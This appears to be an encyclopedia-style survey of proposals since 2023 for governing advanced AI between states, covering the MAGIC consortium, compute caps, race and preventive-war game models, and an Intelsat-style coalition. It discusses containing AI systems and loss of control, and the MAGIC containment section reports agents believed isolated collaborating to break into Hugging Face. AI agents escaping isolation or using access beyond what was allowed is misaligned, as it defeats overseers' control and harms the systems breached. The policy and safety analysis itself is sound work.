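# Monopoly consortia, sabotage deterrence and halt treaties: proposals since late 2023 for governing advanced AI between states

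## The 2023 list of AI institutions and the problems it left open

International AI governance is states' attempt to manage artificial intelligence (AI) jointly through treaties, common standards and shared organisations, much as they manage civil aviation and nuclear energy. Calls for new international AI bodies multiplied in 2023, and two groups of researchers sorted the ideas into short lists of institutional models. More drastic designs followed from October 2023. One is a multinational laboratory with the sole right to build the most advanced systems (the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC). Another is a standoff in which states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM). Others are draft treaties that would cap the size of AI training runs and halt progress beyond the cap.

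### Frontier training and the case for controlling compute

A modern AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by feeding it enormous amounts of data while an algorithm gradually corrects those numbers. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that performs at human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, though the proposals differ on the exact threshold. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

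Training uses processing power, which the field calls compute. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a specialised AI chip, performs about 990 trillion of these a second at 16-bit precision. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take one H100 about 32 years. A thousand H100s would take twelve days at full speed, and somewhat longer in practice, since real clusters never reach it.

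Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, argued that compute is a better point of control than data or algorithms because it is physical and easy to detect, and because cloud providers already track the size of the runs they host. They cited an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could at that time gather enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, noted that only a few countries host the cloud industry and the semiconductor supply chain, which could provide leverage over states that hesitate to join an agreement.

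A compute threshold is a rule that requires a developer to report a training run, seek approval for it or abandon it if the run exceeds a stated number of FLOP. In July 2023, the AI company Conjecture recommended two thresholds to the British government in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce*. Runs above a lower "Frontier Threshold" would be subject to reporting and audits, and the government would prohibit runs above a higher "Horizon Threshold" by default.

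Any such threshold measures compute rather than danger. Better algorithms produce more capable models from the same compute, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes less effective. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted this and proposed lowering the threshold over time. Ho and colleagues cited estimates that the compute cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that rate held, matching the performance of a $100 million training run would cost $1 million four years later, and many more actors could afford it. The chips also have many ordinary uses, so tight control of them burdens people who have no interest in frontier AI.

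### Loss of control and domination by a rival

The later designs respond to two fears. The first is that developers will build systems they cannot control. In *Taking Control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) treated this as a risk of human extinction. They paired the MAGIC laboratory with a worldwide compute cap so that the laboratory's researchers could study how to control powerful systems without the pressure of a race.

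The other fear is that one state will reach superintelligence first and dominate the rest. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the political science of war to argue that this prospect creates a significant risk of pre-emptive attack.

A government worried only about losing control wants everyone, itself included, to stop developing advanced AI, while one worried about domination wants its rivals to stop and has a reason to hurry if they will not, which makes an accident more likely. Ho and colleagues saw an early form of this reasoning in 2023, when opponents of AI regulation were appealing to national competitiveness.

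### The models on the two lists

Ho and colleagues, a team drawn from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, published their list in July 2023. They began with eight functions that an international body might perform, from safety research to the control of inputs such as chips, and grouped them into four institutions:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would establish what experts agree on about the technology's opportunities and risks.
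- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or buy advanced systems and spread access to them.
- An AI Safety Project would gather leading researchers, with ample compute and access to companies' models, to work on technical safety.

In September 2023, Maas and Villalobos's *International AI Institutions* reviewed forty-nine proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. All four of the July institutions fit within this wider list.

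| Model | What it does | Usual precedent | Counterpart on the July list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | Establishes shared facts without recommending policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | Gives states a forum to agree on a response and on informal norms | G7, G20 | None |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | Aligns national rules and helps states carry them out | International Civil Aviation Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
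| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Prevents dangerous production or spread through bans, licences and inspections | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | The same organisation's monitoring role |
| Stabilization and emergency response | Warns of incidents and coordinates the reaction | Financial Stability Board | None |
| International joint research | Pools effort on a common project, sometimes as a monopoly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |
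| Distribution of benefits or access | Supplies the technology to those who lack it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |

The July list is tentative about the functions that a difficult agreement between rivals would need. Ho and colleagues marked compliance monitoring and control of inputs as useful for managing geopolitical risk, but only as a "maybe" for ensuring safe development. They named no international body then monitoring compliance, and the only existing control of inputs they listed was semiconductor export controls. They treated agreements resembling arms control as a more distant possibility. States might refuse to join for fear that others would cheat in secret or that inspectors would steal their secrets, and negotiations over inspection often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

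Maas and Villalobos found far more support for enforcement. Much of the literature they read called for some kind of "IAEA for AI", and they also recorded objections to the idea. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but it took a leading part in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and it gained its stronger inspection powers in 1997. If an AI inspectorate developed at the same pace, it would take 40 years to gain comparable powers.

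### Six obstacles to cooperation

A list of institutions does not show which obstacle each one removes. For that, political scientists have a vocabulary of cooperation problems, specific obstacles that keep states from gains they could make together. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), argued that states shape institutions to fit the problems they face, and they separated those problems with some care. (Snidal later joined the team behind the July 2023 list.)

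An enforcement problem arises when everyone may be better off under an agreement, but each party would gain even more by secretly breaking it. In a distribution problem, the parties would prefer any of several agreements to none but disagree about which is best. Canada and the United States, for example, may know how many salmon their fleets will catch and still disagree about how to divide them. The two problems usually occur together, though one can matter much more than the other. Koremenos and colleagues observed that where a first strike could paralyse an opponent, enforcement matters far more than how many arms each side may keep. States would be in a similar position if a lead in AI were decisive.

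The number of actors covers everyone who affects the others or is affected by them, along with inequalities of power among them. Koremenos and colleagues conjectured that the worse the enforcement problem, the more restrictive an institution's membership will be, since a small club can monitor and punish its members more easily. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI, because a state outside the club could build the system that members have forbidden themselves.

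States face three kinds of uncertainty, which call for different remedies. They may be uncertain about others' behaviour, such as whether a rival has kept a ban on biological weapons. They may be uncertain about the state of the world, and so about the consequences of their own or others' actions, as when they divide a seabed without knowing how much oil it holds. Or they may be uncertain about others' preferences, such as whether a neighbour is arming for its own security or for expansion. For AI, the corresponding unknowns are whether a secret training run is under way, whether a given system would escape control, and whether a rival wants safety or supremacy.

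By this measure, the 2023 models address some problems better than others. Scientific bodies reduce uncertainty about the state of the world, and inspection does the same for how states behave. Sharing benefits eases disputes over distribution and gives weaker states a reason to join. Enforcement is harder, because an institution that relies on its members to punish cheats works only if punishing them is in the members' interest.

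### A race between two states

A small game shows what enforcement requires. Each year, states A and B each choose whether to restrain their AI programmes or race. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first in each cell.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If they play once, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

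States can sustain restraint when they face the same choice every year. Suppose each state shows restraint until the other cheats, then races for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff received next year. Permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is at least 1/2. Koremenos and colleagues used this minimum to measure the severity of an enforcement problem. The more tempting cheating is, the more weight states must give the future for an agreement to hold.

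Poor monitoring raises the minimum δ. If a side that cheats receives 5 a year for k years before the other side notices, restraint requires δ^k to be at least 1/2. The minimum δ is then about 0.71 when detection takes two years and 0.84 when it takes four. Uncertainty about behaviour therefore makes the enforcement problem worse, even with the same yearly payoffs.

All this assumes that the cheated state survives to retaliate. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to be neighbours for a long time does not deter them, because a dead victim cannot punish the shooter. The same problem arises in the race game if a dash to superintelligence settles the contest permanently. If a dash succeeds with probability q, the winner collects 5 every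 year, and if it fails, both states keep racing and collect 1 each. The average yearly value of a dash is then 1 + 4q, which exceeds the 3 from restraint whenever q is above one half. This condition does not depend on the discount factor, so no amount of patience makes the agreement safe. Lowering q does help, for example by catching the dash while others can still stop it.

Beliefs about losing control also matter. Suppose a dash is sure to beat the rival, but the winner then loses control of its own system with probability r and gets nothing. The dash is now worth 5(1 − r) a year, which is less than restraint if r is above 40 per cent. Two governments that both believed r was that high would have no reason to cheat. But a government that put the risk at 10 per cent would expect 4.5 a year from a dash and go ahead, however firmly its rival believed the higher figure. Scientific agreement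 about the risk could therefore partly replace enforcement.

### Bargains that a power shift undoes

States can also fail to make peace when neither has cheated or misread the other. In a commitment problem, both sides prefer some bargain to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it and cannot bind itself in advance. Fearon analyzed the case of a rising state facing a declining one, which closely fits an AI race.

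Suppose control of everything in dispute is worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so that permanent control is worth 10. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only 10 per cent from next year on, and war would cost it 1. Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, the rising state can at most concede everything this year, which is worth 1. From next year, war would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to the declining state, so the rising state could take everything without a fight. The declining state therefore attacks now. If its chance of winning had fallen only from 50 to 45 per cent, waiting would be worth 4.15 and it would have kept the peace.

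Under Fearon's general condition, preventive war is rational when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, and c is the declining state's cost of war. The declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if neither state is greedy or misinformed. A higher cost of war can deter it. In the example above, a cost of more than 4 would be enough, and the cost between nuclear powers might well be higher than that.

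Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that a large, rapid shift in the distribution of power is also the mechanism behind pre-emptive attacks and wars over assets that themselves confer power. Chips and frontier models look like such assets. A state that concedes them weakens its position in later bargaining.

Fearon noted that a rising state may gain by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, since doing so removes the motive to attack it. The political scientists Debs and Monteiro pointed to another way to avoid preventive war, which Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises. Military build-ups take time, so if rivals can see one fully, their threat to strike before it is complete can deter the state from starting. A nuclear programme is easier to see because it takes years and needs large facilities, but it is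 less clear whether an AI project is as visible.

### The gap claim

The case for the designs published since October 2023 depends on whether they add something that both 2023 lists lacked, and whether that addition solves cooperation problems that the listed institutions leave unsolved. The lists already included "enforcement of standards or restrictions" and "international joint research", which cover bans and shared laboratories. That leaves three possible additions: an exclusive right to build frontier AI, coercion outside any institution, and a halt with no fixed end date.

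Exclusive rights are the feature least likely to be new. In a paper published on 13 October 2023, just after both surveys, Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that their consortium, MAGIC, "goes further than other proposals" in demanding an immediate restriction on all outside development of advanced AI. But Maas and Villalobos had already described joint research projects that exclude everyone else, with the Baruch Plan of 1946 for an international nuclear monopoly as the precedent. They also cited an earlier version of MAGIC by Miotti, called the "Multilateral AGI Consortium", which included the moratorium. In July, Conjecture, where Miotti worked, had asked for a secure multinational facility to take over research on powerful autonomous systems from private firms. The Collaborative in Ho and colleagues' July list, by contrast, might build frontier systems but would not require anyone else to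 stop.

Neither list includes coercion between states as a model, partly because of how the two studies defined their scope. Maas and Villalobos covered only new institutions. They set aside unilateral measures such as export controls as a separate approach and left military alliances for later research. They recorded force only where it would act through an institution, as in Nindler's proposal for an enforcement agency that the United Nations Security Council could back with arms in extreme cases. Koremenos and colleagues likewise counted only explicit, negotiated arrangements as institutions and excluded tacit bargains. A deterrence regime that rests on threats alone would fall outside both studies, so its absence from their lists is poor evidence that earlier writers had overlooked it.

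The open-ended halt was only partly new. Maas and Villalobos had listed "bans and moratoria" first among the mechanisms for their enforcement model, and the campaign group PauseAI had already proposed an agency to approve training runs above a certain size. But neither survey included a separate model for stopping frontier development everywhere, including in the leading powers, until some condition is met. Maas and Villalobos also concluded that most of the proposals they had read were vague about the attributes an institution would need to work. A later design could therefore fill a gap, even if it wasn't a new kind of institution, by specifying who inspects what, who decides, and what happens to a state that refuses.

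## MAGIC: one multinational laboratory with the sole right to build frontier AI

Others had already suggested an AI monopoly, but MAGIC, the consortium that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed in October 2023, is detailed enough to examine closely. It would be exclusive, the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. It would be safety-focused, with a mandate to put safety ahead of speed. It would be secure, with protections like those around nuclear weapons. And it would be collective: states would found it by treaty, support it jointly and share what it produced.

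Hausenloy and colleagues argued for a monopoly on the grounds that a system might improve rapidly during training, so someone has to watch the run as it happens and be able to abort it. They thought only a central facility could provide such close oversight, and only if nobody was training comparable models elsewhere. Many other proposals of the period relied on testing a model after its developer had finished it.

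### Enforcing the monopoly

Enforcement would begin with cloud providers, since almost all AI companies work with one. Each signatory would order the providers on its territory to block training runs above a set size, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10^24 FLOP. Signatories would verify one another's enforcement, somewhat as an "IAEA for AI" might, but the proposal did not specify who would inspect what.

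They suggested applying the ban through Conjecture's Frontier and Horizon Thresholds, with national authorities overseeing runs between the two. In the companion paper *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil also proposed two tiers but were much stricter about the middle band, where companies would have to give a MAGIC-certified regulator positive evidence that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. Neither paper gave a number for the lower threshold.

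Orders to cloud providers would not stop a government that trains models on its own chips, so members would also have to control the hardware. In 2023 almost any commercial buyer could purchase advanced AI chips, and nobody tracked the chips after they were sold. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a "chip directory" to help members monitor supply, and export controls on the chips, their design blueprints and the equipment for making them. The controls would apply to states that refused to sign and to signatories that broke the rules, so they would both enforce the ban and give outsiders a reason to join. They would work much better against a state that imports its chips than against one that can make them.

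The limit would also have to fall as algorithms improved. At the rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues cited, MAGIC would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^22 FLOP by late 2026 to keep the same capability out of reach. A single H100 could finish a run of that size in about a year. By then the limit would restrict many university departments as well as the few dozen organisations it was written for.

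### What the laboratory would build first

The laboratory's researchers would start by experimenting with the largest existing models, which in 2023 meant systems like OpenAI's GPT-4. They would first try to build a system that matched existing capabilities and that they could prove safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they could not prove safety, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

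Hausenloy and colleagues wanted to reach this goal with new architectures that have known limits rather than by patching current models, because nobody understands the internal computations of current models well enough to say what they cannot do. One candidate was "cognitive emulation", which Conjecture was then pursuing and which tries to make systems predictable by imitating human reasoning. They admitted that such architectures were only a theoretical possibility, with little empirical evidence to support them.

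Safer designs also carry a "safety tax", the capability or speed that a developer gives up for safety. Connecting a system to the internet and giving it more compute makes it more useful and easier to sell, so under competition the unsafe version tends to win. This is the best argument for a monopoly, since a laboratory without rivals can give up capability or speed without losing ground to a competitor. But a monopoly does not by itself produce a safe design. Hausenloy and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol as a precedent. Under that treaty, states phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and industry could switch to safer substitutes. MAGIC's members would ban the dangerous product first and then try to invent the substitute.

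The rule about stopping would therefore matter from the beginning. *Taking control*, by Miotti and Wasil, suggested that regulators might require a developer to show, for example, how its system reaches conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that defeating its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. The paper acknowledged that AI experts did not know how to demonstrate safety in this sense. If MAGIC held itself to the same standard, it might never leave its first stage, and the monopoly would amount to a worldwide halt combined with a research programme. Under a weaker standard, MAGIC's members would be relying on the judgement of the people who wanted to continue.

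Even safety research could create dangers. Hausenloy and colleagues gave the example of a technique for getting the same capability out of a smaller opaque model. Anyone who obtained it could apply it to the largest models available and make them much more powerful. MAGIC would therefore vet its findings before sharing them with other researchers, including those from member states.

### Keeping secrets in and systems contained

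Hausenloy and colleagues wanted MAGIC to be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its sensitive systems would have no connection to outside networks. Scientists would work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and accept monitoring of their private lives. They would also sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison and promise not to work on similar projects after they left. Hausenloy's group suggested a neutral location such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

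The MAGIC paper cites the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep a secret. The project hid the atomic bomb from the public, but Soviet intelligence had informants at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. A consortium that recruited from rival states would probably be easier to infiltrate.

The facility would also have to contain its own AI systems. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents worked together in July 2026 to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. This is evidence that a leading developer can wrongly believe its systems are isolated. Full disconnection from outside networks would be a stronger barrier, but MAGIC would eventually rely on it to contain more capable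 systems.

Secrecy also hinders science. Hausenloy and colleagues accepted that many groups trying different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one central laboratory. As a compromise, they suggested a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, although every additional site would also need guarding. They said less about error-checking. In most sciences, an outside group can find a team's mistakes by repeating its experiment, but under the moratorium no outsider could lawfully train a model large enough to do that.

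### What states would gain by joining

MAGIC mainly targets two cooperation problems. One is a race in which each developer cuts corners because it expects the others to. The other is the exclusion of weaker states, which cannot restrain large foreign companies on their own and have little say over a technology that may harm them badly. Hausenloy and colleagues imagined that the United States and China might champion the project with an initial coalition, which would have to promise early and credibly that every other country could take part.

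Members would share the results. The MAGIC paper predicts that scientific advances would come first, along the lines of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins. Such knowledge costs almost nothing to copy, so every member could have it. If the laboratory later produced general-purpose systems that it could control, those systems might automate a large part of human work, and members would need to agree on how to divide the profits.

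The race game from the previous section shows how sharing could help. Restraint there was worth 3 a year and a dash for superintelligence was worth 1 + 4q, where q is the chance that the dash succeeds. Suppose membership adds 1 a year, which a state would lose by cheating. Restraint is then worth 4, and a dash is the better choice only if q is above three-quarters, rather than one half. Chip controls also help by lowering q.

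However, the early benefits may be worth much less than that. Under the proposal, the moratorium would not cover narrow systems, so companies outside MAGIC could go on building tools for medicine and science, and a state could buy them without joining. Only MAGIC could offer the benefits of powerful general systems, but it might never get permission to build them. A government that joined would give up its own programme immediately in return for a share of benefits that might never arrive.

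Broad membership also conflicts with secrecy, so Hausenloy and colleagues proposed to let every state join the moratorium but admit only a few people to the most advanced research. MAGIC would select expert scientists who had no conflicts of interest and could pass security checks, with as much international representation as possible. This is probably the only workable arrangement, but it weakens the offer to smaller states. Many of them would have no citizens inside the laboratory and would have to trust its account of what it had built and what there was to share.

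### Who controls the monopolist

Hausenloy and colleagues gave MAGIC no voting rule and no formula for dividing its gains. Both omissions would matter most when its researchers reported that a more capable system was probably safe. If every member had a veto, one sceptical state could keep the laboratory idle for ever, and a state that feared its rivals would gain more could pretend to be sceptical. If a majority decided, some governments would be outvoted on a step they believed might kill their entire populations. Weighting votes by power or money would keep the United States and China in MAGIC but deny other states the influence that was supposed to attract them. Later proposals for laboratories owned by a smaller coalition are more specific on this point.

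Another weakness is that MAGIC would regulate AI as well as develop it. *Taking control*, by Miotti and Wasil, makes MAGIC responsible for setting and revising the compute limits, certifying national regulators and doing the research forbidden to everyone else. It would therefore decide how much its potential competitors could build and whether its own work was safe. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also reserves very high-risk AI for a joint laboratory, but suggests a separate council for political decisions, a scientific commission, an agency for standards and monitoring, and a mechanism for settling disputes. That division would give bodies outside the laboratory the job of challenging decisions, though it would not guarantee good ones.

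If the technology turned out to be as powerful as MAGIC's advocates feared, ordinary institutional checks might not be enough. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* that most of the gains from such a project come from combining a monopoly on AGI with limits on the leading country's ability to become a dictatorship. MAGIC provides for the monopoly but includes almost no such limits. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved explosively. Forethought therefore favoured an explicitly temporary coalition of democracies that would offer outside countries major benefits and credible reassurances about their sovereignty.

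Some critics think a monopoly held by governments would be more dangerous than competition. According to the Marketing AI Institute, the policy writer Dean Ball made this objection in response to an open letter in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. He feared that a prohibition would lead to a global body with sole control of the technology, run by governments that already have armies and police, and called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". The objection applies even more directly to MAGIC, which would create such a body on purpose. Its defenders can answer that a private company or a single government might otherwise gain the same power, with fewer partners to restrain it. But the partners in MAGIC could restrain it only if they had real control, which would require rules that the proposal lacks.

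A state might also seize the laboratory. Singapore could not defend it against a great power, and a great power that hosted it could take it over. The state that seized it would start building superintelligence with the world's most advanced research, while the other members would have spent years obeying a ban. In the race game, q would be much higher for that state than for one starting a secret project from nothing. A treaty that makes ordinary cheating harder would make seizing the laboratory more rewarding.

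Even a laboratory that everyone trusts can make a mistake. Suppose five companies are racing and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its system. The chance that at least one loses control is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. A single laboratory with the same 10 per cent risk would be far safer, and without rivals it could probably reduce that risk further. The advantage is smaller if all five companies would make the same error, since they would then tend to fail together.

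The calculation leaves out recovery. With only one frontier laboratory, no outside team would have comparable systems or recent experience to help contain a failure. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil planned for emergencies with monitoring to detect them, alarms to alert officials and a "kill switch" for halting training runs or withdrawing models. Regulators would test these measures in regular drills. But Miotti and Wasil designed the drills around companies and cloud providers, and they gave MAGIC the job of maintaining the system, so an accident at MAGIC could disable the organisation responsible for the response.

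### Would an exempt laboratory be any safer?

The most direct objection to MAGIC came from a supporter of compute caps in the online discussion *International treaty for global compute caps*. The commenter approved of the consortium's absence from *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which Miotti had helped to draft. The commenter argued that a cap is needed because no company, army or international organisation knows how to build AGI safely. If the threshold is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is so high that nobody can be sure crossing it is safe, MAGIC should not cross it either.

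The commenter also argued that people might accept a rule with no exceptions if the reason was that everyone would otherwise die. In the commenter's view, they would be much less willing to accept that a technology was too dangerous for them but safe with a more responsible group.

A defender of MAGIC can reply that the threshold marks the point beyond which nobody can vouch for systems built hastily with current methods, not a size at which every possible system is deadly. Miotti's *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* compares the arrangement to work on lethal pathogens, which governments ban outright or confine to laboratories with very high biosafety levels. In such cases, it matters who does the work because that determines the precautions, the pace and the willingness to stop. Miotti and Wasil would also let MAGIC use its exemption to develop powerful systems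 only once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence that they could do so safely.

This reply refutes the claim that it makes no difference who builds AGI. It is weaker against the premise that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, which Miotti and Wasil largely shared. If MAGIC obeyed its own condition, it would leave the exemption mostly unused until the science improved, and in that case it would be little more dangerous than a ban without exceptions. The extra danger would come from strong pressure to proceed on weak evidence. Member governments would have paid for the laboratory and waited years for its benefits, and its scientists would have built their careers on the project. An independent body with the power to refuse would reduce that danger, but its officers would know much less about what they were judging than biosafety officers, who know in general what pathogen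 they are containing and how it spreads, because even the builders of MAGIC's systems could not yet predict what those systems would be able to do.

### From a consortium to a prohibition

Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility and the legislation needed to enforce the ban. They offered MAGIC as one possible solution and imagined that it might grow out of national moratoria in the United States and a small group of other countries with oversight of most advanced AI development. Miotti and Wasil wanted governments to consider a treaty six months after Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and most of the major AI powers to sign it within a year of the summit. No such treaty existed by November 2024.

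Miotti cited CERN as a precedent for MAGIC. CERN has the world's largest particle collider because colliders are enormously expensive and the physics has no obvious military use. No treaty forbids other countries from building a bigger one. MAGIC would require governments to give up developing frontier AI themselves, which they could afford to do and many of them wanted to do.

Miotti's later proposals put the prohibition first. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from his campaign group ControlAI, has three phases. Countries would first set up laws and institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then create international bodies to keep geopolitical rivalry from undermining those measures. They would wait until the last phase to develop transformative AI under human control. The plan still included a multinational laboratory, called GUARD, but the ban no longer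 depended on the laboratory's success.

By September 2026, Miotti was calling on governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). In June, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti had called an international prohibition "the only solution" because no technical method of controlling such systems was in sight. Members would ban superintelligence at home and respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation. Miotti argued that they had to act soon, before better algorithms and more efficient chips made projects too small to monitor. The June essay exempts no laboratory from the ban. Miotti now maintained that no country had an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence, which is close to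 what the commenter had argued against MAGIC.

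## Projects owned by a coalition of allies: the Intelsat model and the bridge-power model

A plan for a small group of owners can settle questions that MAGIC's designers left open. In January 2026 Forethought proposed "Intelsat for AGI", an exclusive consortium of the United States and eight allies in place of MAGIC's global membership. The proposal includes shares, voting rules and a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought published it as unfinished work and expected many details to be wrong, but readers can use its numbers to check who would control the project. In November 2025, researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and other institutions proposed a non-exclusive coalition, in which middle powers would build frontier models together and leave everyone else free to do the same.

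### Founders, investors and outsiders

Forethought's proposed founders are the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. Taiwan makes chips that no other country can yet replace, but Forethought left it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan could invest later as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. China, the European Union and companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy shares.

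Members would agree not to train any model above 10^27 FLOP without the project's approval. That limit is a thousand times higher than MAGIC's, and 100,000 H100s would need about four months at full speed to reach it. To get approval, a developer would have to accept oversight showing that its model was not gaining the ability to automate AI research. The monopoly is therefore narrower than MAGIC's. The reasoning in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is that a project should restrict the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. Forethought was unsure whether developers could separate the two. Separating them may be hard because a model that writes excellent software already has much of what an AI researcher needs.

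The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would eventually build superintelligence. Forethought expected the project to bring AGI sooner, but accepted this because a large lead would let the project slow down later, when its systems became dangerous.

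Countries outside the project could be "in good standing" if they verifiably obeyed the training limit and did not attack members. They would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a small share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The project would exclude all other non-members from AI-related trade.

### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

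Intelsat built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States committed to the idea in 1961 and in 1962 created a company, COMSAT, to pursue it. In August 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries. The network reached every inhabited continent in 1969.

Under the agreements, published in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), each participant had a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Users paid for satellite capacity, and the part of the charge that covered capital went back to the owners in proportion to their quotas. The United States started with just over 60 per cent. Later entrants together could hold no more than 17 per cent, which kept the American share above half.

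But the Americans could not decide everything alone. On fourteen kinds of decision, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5 points. If 60 days passed without agreement, the margin fell to 8.5 points for the choice of satellite and for certain budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

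Forethought's January proposal names Intelsat as its preferred model. The main reason, given in Forethought's earlier *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), is that AGI, like satellite communication, would have mainly commercial uses but also great strategic importance. The earlier study offers Intelsat as a complement to the usual models, CERN and the Manhattan Project, and does not claim that it is clearly better. The United States could have built the network alone, but it took on partners to gain prestige and influence in developing countries. It kept the first negotiations small because American officials feared that the Soviet Union would stall talks at the United Nations and that developing countries would demand one vote each. In the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), Kuwait's delegates objected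 that, if each country's investment were based on its use of the system, fewer than ten countries would hold over two-thirds of the shares and govern Intelsat.

In return for favourable terms in 1964, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped its vote at 40 per cent and took management away from COMSAT. Forethought's draft treaty contains a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The precedent is weakest here, because European governments could accept a poor deal when they expected America's technological lead to shrink. If AI began to improve itself, the lead might grow, and the United States might no longer need its partners by the time of the renegotiation. Forethought noted that the United States would then be less willing to give up later influence. The allies would also have less reason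 to believe its promise, which is the commitment problem that Fearon described.

### Votes and profits under the proposed rules

Forethought proposes giving 52 per cent of the equity to the United States and 15 per cent to the other eight founders combined. Later investors could buy 23 per cent in stages. The last 10 per cent would go to all countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half divided by population. Companies would receive profits but no votes.

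The table applies these shares to an invented profit of $100 billion. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, so the example assumes that the reserved 10 per cent carries no votes.

| Holder | Equity | Profit | Votes if companies buy the 23% | Votes if countries buy the 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $52bn | 77.6% | 57.8% |
| Eight other founders | 15% | $15bn | 22.4% | 16.7% |
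| Later investors | 23% | $23bn | 0 | 25.6% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | $10bn | 0 | 0 |

Forethought put the American share of the vote at 52 per cent, which is correct only if every share carries a vote. Either way, the United States could win ordinary decisions alone, since they need a simple majority. Major decisions need two-thirds. They include which company builds AGI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy a model and which outsiders are in good standing. The United States could also take these decisions alone at the start, before anyone but the founders had invested, or later if companies bought all the available shares. To prevent this, other countries would have to buy more than 11 of the 23 percentage points available.

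The allies' real protection is a second requirement that two-thirds of the founders consent. With nine founders that means six, so the Five Eyes could not overrule the four chip suppliers. Forethought included this requirement in its description of the proposal but left it out of the draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Any ally negotiating from the draft would need to add it.

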